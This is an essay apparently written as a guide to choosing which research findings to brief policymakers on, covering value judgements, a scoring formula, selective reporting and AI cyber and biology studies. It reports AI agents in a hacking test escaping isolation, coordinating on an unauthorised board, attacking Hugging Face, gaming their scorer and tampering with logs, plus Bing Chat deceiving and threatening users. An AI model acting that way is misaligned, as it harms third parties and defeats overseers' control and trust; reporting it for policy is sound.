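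When no decision is pending, a finding is worth roughly what it would add to a later decision, multiplied by the chance that the decision comes up and the policymaker still remembers the finding. If the alarming result would add 25 and that chance is one in five, it is worth 5 today. Legislators forget a great deal, so the chance is probably lower for most research results.

Basic facts are more likely to help because they bear on many decisions. Someone who understands that developers train AI models rather than programming their behaviour line by line can use this when considering testing, legal liability or incident reporting. Using it once makes them more likely to remember it. But briefers can use "general understanding" as an excuse to keep a favourite result. A briefer who can't name a later decision that the result might affect should probably drop it.

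### Whose benefit counts

The example put the harm at 100 and the cost of the rule at 15, but it didn't specify who bears them. Suppose the harm would fall on the public, and voters would blame the official for a tenth of the harm but for the rule's full cost. The official would be blamed for 15 with the rule and at most 10 without it, so the rule would be bad for their career even if the harm were certain. The alarming result would therefore be worth nothing to the official's career, even though it would be worth 25 to the public.

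Officials hold their powers on the public's behalf, so a briefer should ask what would help them serve the public. People can honestly disagree about what that means. A minister who cares more about new businesses might put the cost of the same rule at 45. For that minister, even the alarming result, a 40% chance of harm, would not justify the rule. The finding could therefore settle one minister's decision and be useless to another, though both accept the same facts and neither has made a mistake.

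Which facts are worth communicating depends on whom the decision is meant to benefit. In the FDA guide, Fischhoff describes interviews in which first-time mothers explained what mattered to them in deciding whether to vaccinate a child. None mentioned herd immunity, the protection that vaccinated people give to those who cannot have the vaccine. Herd immunity matters a lot to parents who want to protect other people's children as well as their own, but little to parents who consider only their own.

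A review of published messages found that vaccine sceptics addressed the mothers' concerns better than public health officials did. The officials did not even present their view of vaccine safety. They had good evidence but gave people parts of it that were less relevant to those concerns.

Fischhoff also notes that any standard for what to include involves judging whose needs count, even if the judgement is that everyone's count equally. Hearing about the risks of death, stroke and facial paralysis was enough for most of the surgical patients. If the risk of a heart attack mattered greatly to patients with some special need, a doctor might have to mention it too, which would take time from everyone else.

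A finding can have negative value for a speaker who is promoting a cause. For example, a reassuring result might stop an official from passing a rule, so someone campaigning for the rule would rather the official never heard it. Leaving the result out for that reason is selective reporting, which can mislead the official even if every finding in the briefing is true.

Some findings, such as a result showing that a safeguard fails, would also help people who want to do harm. A minister usually needs to know that the safeguard fails, how badly, and what a repair would cost, but seldom how to defeat it. A briefer can give those conclusions in an ordinary meeting and use a secure channel to share the method with only the few officials who need it to fix the problem.

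### Whether the choice can be neutral

Many scientists would rather leave all these value judgements to politicians. Roussos calls this the neutral advisor ideal and quotes a line attributed to Margaret Thatcher, "advisors advise, ministers decide." Under this ideal, scientists supply facts free of their own moral and political values, and politicians decide what to do.

The best arguments for the ideal are democratic. Voters choose politicians partly for their values and can vote them out, but they don't elect scientists. If scientists' values shape their advice, those values shape policy too. The philosopher Liam Kofi Bright finds another argument, about trust, in W. E. B. Du Bois. Science can guide policy only if the public trusts it, and the public will trust scientists only if they seem to care only about the truth.

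Philosophers have long doubted that scientists can keep their values out of their work. Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that anyone who accepts a hypothesis must decide how much evidence is enough, which depends on how bad it would be to be wrong. In 2012, Katie Steele considered how scientists who advise policymakers may have to make value judgements even when reporting their results.

Suppose an adviser's evidence puts the chance of the harm in the example between 8% and 20%, and the official wants a single number. The official will act if the adviser answers 18% but not if the adviser answers 10%. To choose between those answers, the adviser has to judge whether a needless rule or an unprevented harm would be worse, which was supposed to be the official's job.

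The adviser can avoid that choice by giving the whole range, but still has to pick which findings to present, because no one can do this for forty findings in 45 minutes. Roussos thinks philosophers have focused too much on how scientists supply probabilities. Scientists also help to define the problem, suggest policies and work out their consequences, and values can influence each of these tasks.

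Roger Pielke, who writes on science policy, offers a more modest ideal. He compares advisers to people helping a visitor choose a restaurant. An "Issue Advocate" tries to get the visitor to eat at a particular place, while an "Honest Broker" describes all the relevant restaurants and lets the visitor choose. Pielke also accepts open advocacy, and objects mainly to advocates who pose as neutral. Many later writers have treated the Honest Broker as the ideal for scientists because it widens the range of choices.

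An Honest Broker still has to decide which restaurants are relevant. Leaving out the expensive ones is a judgement about money, and a broker with time to describe only three will make several more judgements. Sheila Jasanoff, who studied scientific advisers in American government, found that their work contained "large doses of social and political judgement". In one case, the US Environmental Protection Agency asked scientists whether a pesticide was safe, and they ended up considering what farmers could use instead and what precedent a ban would set as well. Jasanoff doubts that anyone can confine advisers to technical questions.

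Some selections can be more slanted than others, though the critics are right that none is free of values. The philosopher Philip Kitcher distinguishes judging whether evidence is good enough, given what is at stake for people, from accepting a conclusion because it makes money or helps a political cause. Hardly anyone defends accepting conclusions for those reasons, but philosophers disagree about how far scientists should consider the stakes when judging evidence.

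Kitcher would replace neutrality with transparency, which takes a briefer only a sentence or two. The briefer might tell a minister, "I chose these three findings because you said you were most worried about the cost to small companies. If security matters more to you, I would choose different ones." The minister can then ask for those findings.

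## Choosing findings for one meeting: a worked example

A briefer with six sound findings and time for three has to compare findings that are good in different ways. One may be new but hard to believe, and another easy to believe but half known already. Putting a rough number on each test makes the comparison easier to check:

score per minute = [(1 − k) × b × u − m × h] ÷ minutes needed

- k is the chance that the policymaker already knows the finding.
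- b is the chance that they will believe it, if it is new to them.
- u is the benefit if they believe it, from 0 to 10.
- m is the chance that they will misread it in a harmful way.
- h is the harm that the misreading would do, on the same scale as u.

This is an aid to thought, not an established formula. It leaves out soundness, which the briefer has already checked.

The first three terms multiply because a finding helps only if it is new, believed and useful. If there is a 50% chance that it is new and a 50% chance that the policymaker would then believe it, the briefer can expect a quarter of the full benefit. Adding the terms would give a new and important finding a high score even if the policymaker were certain to reject it. Harm is a separate term because a policymaker who has already heard a finding can still misread it.

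Suppose the meeting takes place in early December 2026 and lasts 30 minutes, 15 of them set aside for findings. The legislator is new to AI and sits in the House of Lords, which is considering the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. According to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, the government is looking at how serious AI incidents and near misses could be reported. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation, warned that any duty to report them might fall only on the operators of essential services that suffer an attack, not on AI companies. Later that day the briefer meets an aide who works full time on cyber security.

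### The cyber range result

A cyber range is a simulated computer network for practising attacks. On 1 December the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published results from Zero Energy, its hardest range so far. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that these two OpenAI models broke in without human help in every run they completed. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never succeeded.

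Zero Energy imitates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. Its designers deliberately left no way in. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) explains that AISI built it with the security company SpecterOps, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), a government agency, helped review its design. The models started on an attacker's computer that could reach the network but had no login for it. They had to recover a scrambled form of the password for the research network's main administrator account. They received no other guidance, so they formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen models do in its earlier ranges.

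GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, as Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an infrastructure fault cut short its twelfth. The median successful run cost $168 and took 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with $429 and 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra. AISI spent five months building the range and, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete an easier AISI range only in April, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

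The result has some large limitations. AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally make the models refuse to help with attacks. The range's machines had automatic protection, but no security team was watching or responding. AISI had turned off a Windows feature that protects stored credentials, because it worked badly in the simulation. A misconfigured router let the models disguise their connections as coming from inside the network, so they could reach protected systems without first breaking into the outward-facing ones.

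AISI calls the result "a floor, not a ceiling", as quoted in The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). That is fair insofar as a bigger budget or a human partner could help the models do better. But the router error made the test easier, so the result isn't a floor for an attack that starts outside the network. Independent testing also supports the jump in ability, at least for the older Astra. Irregular, a security firm that worked with OpenAI, reports in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the model solved 86 of 226 hacking challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

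Much of the result's value to a legislator comes from the NCSC's response. Its deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, said the result doesn't prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team, but he added that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* lists the NCSC's advice, which includes dealing with vulnerabilities within hours and taking old systems offline if nobody can monitor them. Haigh said only the urgency of this advice was new. A legislator could use the advice to ask whether the bill's security duties are strict enough.

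Press coverage shows how easily people could misread the result. Several headlines gave the time as five hours, which was the time of the fastest run and about a third of the median. Mathur described Zero Energy as an attack on a "small, weakly defended company network", but that was how AISI had described the easier range from April.

### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 OpenAI was running AI agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a real company whose website people use to share AI models. These figures come from an investigation by METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, as summarised in noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*.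 ITPro reports that OpenAI's models gained access to Hugging Face's production database.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that within four hours the agents had developed a way to cheat that worked across the whole of ExploitGym. They then worked together for days to trick the scoring program into accepting the cheats, and tried to tamper with logs. The investigators concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face to find out how the scoring program worked.

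Many people will have heard a different motive. In July The Decoder reported OpenAI's explanation that the agents had broken in to steal the test's solutions. A briefer who repeats this would give the legislator an outdated account that makes the agents' behaviour look simpler than it was.

Two METR staff and Greenblatt, of Redwood Research, spent six days in total at OpenAI's offices and concentrated on the week of 7 to 13 July. In the report's opening, which beSpacific (2026) republished, the investigators state that OpenAI made no redactions important to the conclusions other than those they point out. OpenAI did not pay for the work, though it and other developers give METR free access to models. A bigger weakness is that 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined were fake. The finding that the agents coordinated an attack is much better supported than any explanation of why they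 did it.

The break-in is relevant to who should report AI incidents. Hugging Face could see that someone was attacking it, but the message board and the transcripts were on OpenAI's side. If only victims had to report, the government might never learn about either. Official concern also makes the finding easier to believe. Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, called the recent incidents "a serious reminder of the risks".

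### Scoring six candidates

The briefer has four other findings to consider.

- **Time horizon trend.** The length of task that AI models can complete on their own keeps doubling.
- **Anthropic's review.** After the break-in, Anthropic checked 141,006 of its own cyber test runs for similar behaviour. The Blaze's *This team accidentally let AIs loose to attack companies* (2026) reports that it found six in which a model had attacked real systems, or about 1 in 23,500.
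- **Open-weight lag.** Anyone can download an open-weight model and remove its safeguards. AISI found that recent ones matched the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap was six to ten months.
- **Refusal rate.** In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests that tried to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

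All the inputs in this table are invented. Only k differs between the two listeners.

| Finding | b | u | m | h | Minutes | k, legislator | Score, legislator | k, aide | Score, aide |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon trend | 0.6 | 8 | 0.3 | 3 | 4 | 0.1 | 0.86 | 0.8 | 0.02 |
| Hugging Face break-in | 0.7 | 9 | 0.3 | 4 | 5 | 0.2 | 0.77 | 0.8 | 0.01 |
| Cyber range result | 0.8 | 9 | 0.4 | 4 | 5 | 0.3 | 0.69 | 0.9 | −0.18 |
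| Anthropic's review | 0.6 | 3 | 0.2 | 2 | 2 | 0.1 | 0.61 | 0.4 | 0.34 |
| Open-weight lag | 0.7 | 4 | 0.2 | 2 | 4 | 0.1 | 0.53 | 0.4 | 0.32 |
| Refusal rate | 0.5 | 2 | 0.3 | 2 | 2 | 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.5 | −0.05 |

For the legislator, the time horizon trend scores (0.9 × 0.6 × 8 − 0.3 × 3) ÷ 4, or 0.86. For the aide, the first factor drops from 0.9 to 0.2, which lowers the score to 0.015.

The refusal rate gets a low b because a company is reporting good news about its own product. The rate is also easy to misread. An attacker can try again after a refusal, but a legislator might think that attackers will fail nine times in ten. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of working, an attacker who tried ten times would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once.

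The legislator's top three findings take 14 minutes. For the aide, only Anthropic's review and the open-weight lag score well above zero, and together they take six minutes. The other nine minutes would be better spent on the aide's questions than on the week's biggest story, because the aide has already read the report.

The aide may still have missed a detail of that story, such as the router error. With k at 0.5, b at 0.9, u at 4, and m × h at 0.1, that detail would score 1.7 for one minute of the meeting, twice as much as anything in the table. With specialists, it often helps to score the details separately from the headline.

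Using the same m for both listeners understates the aide's score for the cyber range result, since a specialist is less likely to misread it. If m fell from 0.4 to 0.1, the aide's score would rise from −0.18 to 0.06, which is still too low to justify five minutes.

### Doubling and halving the inputs

The inputs are guesses, so the briefer should see what happens when they are wrong. Each row below changes one number for the legislator.

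| Change | New score | Change in rank |
|---|---|---|
| Time horizon trend: h doubles to 6 | 0.63 | 1st to 3rd |
| Time horizon trend: b halves to 0.3 | 0.32 | 1st to 5th |
| Hugging Face break-in: m halves to 0.15 | 0.89 | 2nd to 1st |
| Cyber range result: k doubles to 0.6 | 0.26 | 3rd to 5th |
| Refusal rate: u doubles to 4 | 0.60 | 6th to 5th |

Doubling the benefit of the refusal rate quadruples its score, because the expected harm stays the same. This makes scores near zero especially unstable.

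The change to the cyber range result is the most worrying, because 0.6 is as easy to defend as 0.3. By the meeting, AI and hacking would have been in the news for several days. IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* reports that the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee on 30 November that AI tools appeared to have enabled an attack on the Department for Work and Pensions. AISI's result came out the next day. If the legislator has followed this news, Anthropic's review and the open-weight lag replace the cyber range result.

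The briefer can settle this in ten seconds by asking, "Did you see the AI hacking test in the news this week?" The best use of the score may be to identify which guess matters most, and so which question to ask first.

### What the score leaves out

The score treats each finding as if the legislator heard it alone. But a legislator who hears about both the break-in and Anthropic's review is less likely to misread the break-in as a sign that AI agents attack companies every day. (The review covers a different company's models, so it doesn't show how often OpenAI's agents do this.) Suppose the review halves the chance of that misreading, which adds 0.6 points to the break-in's value. If the briefer credits those points to the review, the review's score rises from 0.61 to 0.91, the highest of any finding for the legislator.

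The open-weight lag is even harder to interpret alone, because a gap of four to seven months means little to someone who doesn't know what the best closed models can do. Together with the cyber range result, it suggests that anyone might be able to download a model with similar skills and no working safeguards by the middle of 2027. AISI cautions that the measured lag does not predict whether open models will repeat the latest jumps, but Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves Britain’s toughest cyber test* reports that the institute thinks comparable open models may appear in 2027.

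The table also omits background information. A legislator who thinks engineers write a rule for everything an AI system does will probably assume that someone at OpenAI ordered the attack. If that assumption lowers b for the break-in from 0.7 to 0.35, the finding loses 2.5 of its 3.8 points. A three-minute explanation of how developers train models could restore those points, so it would be worth 0.84 points a minute, not counting its use in later decisions.

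The briefer would then have 17 minutes of material for a 15-minute slot. Dropping the time horizon trend leaves the explanation, the break-in and the cyber range result, with two minutes for Anthropic's review. Dropping the cyber range result instead would give a total of 9.08 points rather than 9.10, a meaningless difference when the inputs are made up. The better reason to keep the cyber range result is that it bears on the bill, while the time horizon trend could wait for another meeting.

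Decimal places can make guesses look like measurements. In the legislator's column, the gap between 0.86 and 0.15 probably reflects a real difference, but the gap between 0.77 and 0.69 doesn't. A briefer who loves a finding can also easily raise its u from 6 to 9 without realizing that this is why, so it helps to write down the inputs before calculating anything and to have a colleague fill in the table separately. The two can then discuss any large disagreements.

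### What two real documents chose

The findings selected for two documents from spring 2026 are very different from those in the table. Both documents came out before the break-in and the cyber range result, so they couldn't have included either, but they also contain very few similar findings.

*Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk*, by Andrew Reddie, Oliver Stephenson and Yong-Bee Lim, is an eight-page briefing booklet from the Federation of American Scientists and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. It describes three views of AI: that it is mostly hype, that it may lead to superintelligence, and that it is a powerful but normal technology. It then breaks risk down into threat, vulnerability and consequence, and recommends policies meant to make sense on any of the three views, but it reports no experimental results.

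This is a reasonable choice for a booklet with thousands of possible readers. Its writers can't estimate k for each reader, and a way of organising the subject stays useful longer than a test result. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, AISI's estimate of the doubling time of the time horizon for cyber tasks fell from eight months to 4.7 in the three months to February 2026, so any printed figure would soon have needed replacing. Even the booklet's general remark that "fully autonomous operations remain limited" in cyberattacks looks doubtful after Zero Energy.

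But a legislator who read only the booklet would know how to sort evidence about AI without having seen any. Its most useful page for a meeting may be the one with questions for policymakers to ask anyone who proposes a policy. Two of them are what evidence would change that person's mind and whether it will arrive in time to act. A briefer could prepare by answering both.

The other document is a one-page *Meeting Cheat Sheet* that Alon Torres, a citizen advocate, prepared for meetings with congressional offices in Washington. For a 30-minute meeting, it allots two minutes to introductions, five to who is concerned about AI, seven to key concepts, eight to solutions, and eight to questions and the request. The request includes a ban on superintelligence and an international treaty.

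The sheet's six "key stats to drop" are a poll, two counts of signatures, the number of countries that signed a declaration, an AI company head's estimate of the chance of catastrophe, and the statement that the US has no federal safety requirements for AI development. None comes from testing an AI system. This selection makes sense for an advocate. If u measures how far a fact moves a legislator towards supporting a treaty, a poll showing that 97% of Americans want rules for AI scores high, because it makes support look politically safe. The same poll scores much lower if u measures how much a fact improves the legislator's understanding of the choice.

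*Congressional Briefing Printouts* (Torres, 2026) explains that the sheet is for private use and that a separate four-page document, to be left with the office, covers AI progress and cases of misbehaviour. Torres therefore uses the conversation for endorsements and leaves the findings in a document that busy staff may never read. The sheet also includes background that the table lacked, starting its key concepts with the idea that AI is "grown, not built".

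Some of its prepared answers would fail the soundness check. One is that experts disagree about the size of the risk but not its existence, and that "even the floor is 10%", which ignores sceptics such as LeCun. Another is that AI's creators understand about 3% of it, with no source or explanation of what the percentage measures. These answers are harmful because a legislator who is new to AI may well believe them.

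The sheet also includes García Martínez's warning against changing the message for each audience. The briefer can still give the legislator and the aide different findings, provided the briefer would be happy for each to see the other's list. Only the legislator hears about the break-in, because the aide already knows about it. If the briefer had instead left out Anthropic's review because the legislator's fear seemed useful, the aide's list would reveal the omission.

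## How a selection of true findings can mislead

The three findings that scored highest for the legislator all make AI look more capable or more dangerous. All three are true, and the briefer did not choose them for being alarming. But a legislator who hears only those three may form a different view from someone who has read all the research. Selective reporting, which means presenting only the true findings that favour one conclusion, can mislead even a listener who reasons well about what they hear.

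### A propagandist who never lies

Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner (2018), in *How to Beat Science and Influence People*, built a computer model of selective reporting.

1. Scientists compare two options, such as an old medical treatment and a new one. They know that the old one works 50% of the time. The new one works 55% of the time, but all they know is that its rate is either 55% or 45%.
2. In each round, the scientists who favour the new option test it a fixed number of times and share their results with colleagues.
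3. Policymakers run no tests. They start out doubting the new option, and each listens to some of the scientists.
4. A propagandist sees every result and passes on to the policymakers only those in which the new option did worse than the old one.
5. Scientists and policymakers update their beliefs on whatever they see, using the same arithmetic of odds as in the earlier examples.

Under many settings of this model, the scientists became almost certain that the new option was better while the policymakers became almost certain that it was worse, even though nobody faked or suppressed a result.

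The propagandist relies on other people's experiments giving misleading results by chance. If the new option works 55% of the time, about 26% of ten-trial studies and 13% of hundred-trial studies will put its success rate below 50%. Scientists who run 1,000 trials will therefore produce about 26 misleading results if they divide them into 100 studies of ten trials, but only one or two if they divide them into ten studies of 100.

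We can roughly estimate how far these results would move a policymaker. Each success multiplies the odds that the new option is better by 55/45, or 1.22, and each failure divides them by the same number, so only the number of successes minus the number of failures matters. The table gives average totals for a policymaker who hears directly from half the scientists and also from the propagandist.

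| How scientists divide 1,000 trials | Heard from scientists | Heard from the propagandist | Total | Policymaker moves from 25% to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 studies of ten trials | +50 | −79 | −29 | 0.1% |
| Ten studies of 100 trials | +50 | −8 | +42 | 99.9% |

The scientists did the same amount of work in both cases. A misleading large study is more convincing than a misleading small one, because it has about six more failures than successes, compared with three. But misleading large studies are so much rarer that the propagandist has too few to share.

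Weatherall and colleagues found that adding scientists to a field often left policymakers worse informed, unless the policymakers also listened to more scientists. Suppose a policymaker listens to ten scientists who each run a ten-trial study, for an average total of +10. If those ten are the whole field, the propagandist can subtract about 8, and the policymaker still moves slowly towards the truth. If the field has twenty scientists, the propagandist can subtract about 16, and the policymaker moves away from the truth.

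Another modelled propagandist runs experiments and publishes only the unfavourable ones. This strategy works best when each study is as small as possible. With 1,000 one-trial studies, the propagandist could publish about 450 failures and withhold all the successes. Selectively passing on other people's results is cheaper and harder to detect, and it often misleads policymakers more.

The model's policymakers naively treat the propagandist's results as if nobody had selected them. A policymaker who knew that scientists had run 100 small studies, and that the propagandist was forwarding every unfavorable one, should be encouraged to receive only 26, because there would have been about 50 if the new option were really worse. The same 26 results can be evidence for or against the new option, depending on whether the policymaker knows how many studies there were and how the propagandist chose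 among them.

### The tobacco companies

Weatherall and colleagues based the model on the history of tobacco. In December 1952 Reader's Digest published "Cancer by the Carton", and in 1953 researchers showed that cigarette tar caused cancer in mice. The heads of six American tobacco companies met that December and agreed to respond with scientific research of their own. In 1954 their new research committee sent a pamphlet to nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policymakers, highlighting research that suited the companies and questioning the rest.

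The committee also supported Wilhelm Hueper, whose research convincingly linked asbestos to lung cancer. His findings were correct, and they were useful to the tobacco companies because people could blame lung cancer on asbestos rather than cigarettes.

The model shows that this strategy could have worked without anyone publishing a false result. A model can't prove that the strategy delayed regulation. Smoking's popularity, including among doctors and legislators, and the companies' donations to politicians may also have delayed it.

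### Misleading people by accident

A well-meaning briefer can produce the same distortion by applying the novelty, belief and benefit tests to each finding separately.

The novelty test favours surprising results, and a result can be surprising because it is a fluke. Weatherall and colleagues tried a version of the model in which a journalist reported only surprising results. Policymakers sometimes came to accept the worse option, but this depended so heavily on the size of the studies that the researchers considered their own findings ambiguous.

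A briefer who applies the belief test can end up dropping reassuring findings, such as OpenAI's refusal rate, because many of them come from companies with an interest in reassuring people. Giving these findings less weight is reasonable, but a briefer who discards them all may have no reassuring findings left to report.

The benefit test can do the most damage. In the earlier example, an official weighed a £15 million rule against a 10% chance of losing £100 million. The alarming study led the official to adopt the rule. The reassuring study didn't change the decision, so it had no value under the test.

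Now suppose researchers have run three such studies independently, and one was alarming and two were reassuring. A briefer who scores them one at a time will present only the alarming study, and the official will adopt the rule. But given all three studies, the chance of harm is about 3.4%, so the expected loss without the rule is only £3.4 million. The briefer's selection has cost the public £11.6 million. The reassuring studies would not have changed the official's decision on their own, but they would have once the official had seen the alarming one.

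This kind of scoring most disadvantages null results, in which researchers find no clear effect. A finding that AI did not help may be big news to a specialist, but it is hardly news to a legislator who never thought AI helped.

### The trial of novices in a biology laboratory

AI models had begun to outscore experts on written biology tests, which raised the fear that they could help an untrained person make a dangerous virus. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether that ability carried over to a real laboratory. Active Site, a research non-profit, ran the trial, and the results surprised many specialists.

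The participants were 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Of these, 77 were randomly chosen to have access to the internet and the leading AI models of mid-2025, with the models' safety filters switched off. The other 76 had only the internet. Over eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions, participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus they worked with can't reproduce on its own. The scientists who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

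The researchers had announced before the trial began that their main measure would be the share of people who completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) did so, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The other results look better for AI. People with AI succeeded more often in four of the five tasks. The largest gap was in growing cells, where 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without it. That gap narrowly missed statistical significance, but it was significant among people who attended at least 35 sessions. When Hong and colleagues combined the tasks in an analysis planned after the trial, they estimated that AI makes success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. They also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group did better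 at 21 of them.

Someone who wants to reassure a minister could therefore say:

> "In the largest trial of its kind, novices with AI were no more likely to complete the work than novices with only the internet."

Someone who wants to worry the same minister could say:

> "Novices with AI got further than the others at 21 of 22 steps."

Both sentences are true. The reassuring one omits that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, because so few people finished. The worrying one omits the main result. It also makes the 21 leads sound independent, but someone who gives up at the second step of a task misses all the later ones too, so an early lead can carry through the whole task.

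Active Site's summary for general readers, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, presents the null result and the positive trend side by side. It concludes that AI probably did not have a large effect in mid-2025, and that detecting a smaller one would take more participants. A briefer could say much the same in two sentences. The main result should come first, because the researchers chose that measure before they knew the outcome. They also had many other measures, some of which were likely to favour AI by chance.

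Anyone who asks should be told who funded the trial. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI companies, was one of the funders and had a representative on the trial's advisory board. Hong and colleagues report that funders were consulted about the design but had no authority over it.

The null result changed experts' estimates of risk only modestly. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 forecasters and specialists to predict the outcome. The median prediction was that 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. After learning the true figure, 65 of them answered again. Their median estimate of the chance of a very large human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, though 30 of them did not change their estimate.

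### The strongest finding on the other side

In the same month, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reported that novices with AI were about four times as accurate as novices without it. The tasks were difficult biology problems that people solve at a computer, and some took as long as 13 hours. Novices with AI beat the experts on three of the four tests that experts had also taken.

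This study has weaknesses too. It had only 57 participants, a few of whom found some of the test questions online. Its main limitation for a minister is that it involved no laboratory work. It measured whether people could find the right answer, while Active Site's trial measured whether they could make something work. The two results are compatible, and a minister who hears only one will probably be too frightened or too relaxed. The Hindustan Times feature *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* (May 2026) reported both studies within a few paragraphs, which suggests that both can be explained briefly.

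The null result is also becoming outdated. People disagreed about whether the novices had failed because they lacked practical skill, which no chatbot could supply, or because the 2025 models weren't good enough. In November 2026, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans) examined the participants' conversations with the models and found that wrong advice was part of the problem. Newer models no longer made several of those mistakes. The trial is therefore not enough evidence for a briefer in December 2026 to claim that current models are harmless.

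### What companies choose to disclose

A briefer can select only from what researchers have published, and companies have often already chosen what to publish. Casper and colleagues give the example of Bing Chat, which Microsoft launched in February 2023 and which sometimes deceived or threatened its users. Microsoft fixed the problems but never published a report on the decisions that caused them, though other developers could have learned from one. Casper and colleagues describe this as part of a wider change. Developers commonly released the code and methods behind their best models before 2020 but have since become more selective.

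They describe only one specific case of withholding, Bing Chat, but there are others. *Smokescreen* (Hiscott, 2025) cites reporting that Meta may have submitted a specially tuned version of a model to a benchmark and released a different one. If so, the score was real, but it was for a model the public couldn't use.

There is another gap in the evidence from trials that measure how much AI helps people do something dangerous. A table in Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) covers seven AI companies and lists such a trial for only one, Anthropic, with eight to ten people in each group. A minister can't tell from the table whether each of the other six ran no trial or ran one and didn't publish the result, which is a reason to ask companies what they have tested as well as what they found.

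Companies sometimes disclose bad news, as Anthropic's admission about Haiku 4.5 shows. Hiscott also acknowledges that the comparison with tobacco is limited because some AI leaders talk openly about the dangers of their products. A cynic might answer that such openness makes them look like the only people who can deal with those dangers. Either way, a briefer should not assume that company disclosures always err towards reassurance.

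### Making the selection fairer

Several precautions help, and each has a cost.

A briefer should describe the whole body of evidence before giving an example. On AI and biology, they could say, "AI helps novices a lot with biology problems on a computer. The one large laboratory trial found no clear benefit, but it tested models from 2025." Saying this takes about fifteen seconds, but preparing it may take days of reading, and it can't include unpublished results.

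The description should give the combined result where one exists, because counting studies can mislead. In the example with 100 ten-trial studies, about half favour the new option, a quarter favour the old one and the rest are ties. Those counts make the question look unsettled, although the 1,000 trials together leave practically no doubt that the new option is better.

**Stating the rule of selection**, such as "I chose the most recent trials that tested people rather than AI models alone", lets the listener see what is missing. This works best if the briefer sets the rule before looking at the results, as Hong and colleagues did with their main measure. The briefer must then present whatever the rule picks out, even if it is dull. A briefer who already knows the literature can also choose a rule for the results it will produce. For example, "only large randomised trials in real laboratories"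 sounds rigorous, but it admits Active Site's null result and excludes Zhang and colleagues' study.

A briefing should include the strongest contrary finding, the one an opponent would choose, because a briefer can easily look fair by picking a weak one. Presenting it might take five minutes of a fifteen-minute slot, so another finding will have to be dropped. An advocate may also lose support by including it.

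**One test of a selection is whether an informed sceptic would call it fair.** A briefer can quickly imagine the sceptic's answer, but people tend to imagine a sceptic who agrees with them. It is better to send the list to a real one and ask, "Which of these would you replace, and with what?" That may take a day or two, and some sceptics will object to any list that doesn't favour their side. The briefer doesn't have to accept every suggestion, but should be able to explain each refusal.

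A briefer who has time for only one precaution should probably describe the whole body of evidence. A METR researcher who helped run the laboratory trial similarly writes that even a very informative trial is only one source of evidence, and that policymakers should look at all the sources.

### Balance and false balance

A selection can include a contrary finding without giving each side equal time. From 1949 to 1987, American broadcasters had to cover controversial subjects in a balanced way, which in practice meant giving different views roughly equal time. Historians of the tobacco industry argue that the companies used this rule to get their preferred science on the air.

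Weatherall and colleagues modelled a journalist who follows such a rule and reports one study from each side in every round. Policymakers still moved towards the truth, but often much more slowly than if the journalist had picked two studies at random. The rule never made their beliefs more accurate. With ten-trial studies, a pair chosen for balance has on average about 0.5 more successes than failures, while a pair chosen at random has 2 more, so policymakers would learn about a quarter as fast.

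A balanced briefing gives each side weight in proportion to its evidence. The two biology studies deserve similar time because both are informative and they answer different questions. If 20 good studies had found that AI helps novices in the laboratory and one had found that it doesn't, the briefer could mention the exception in one sentence and say that it was one of 21 studies.

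## How many caveats to keep

A briefer telling a legislator about the Zero Energy cyber range could describe every limitation of the test, from the missing security team to the misconfigured router. Explaining them all to a newcomer might take three of the five minutes set aside for the finding, and the legislator might remember the router instead of the break-in.

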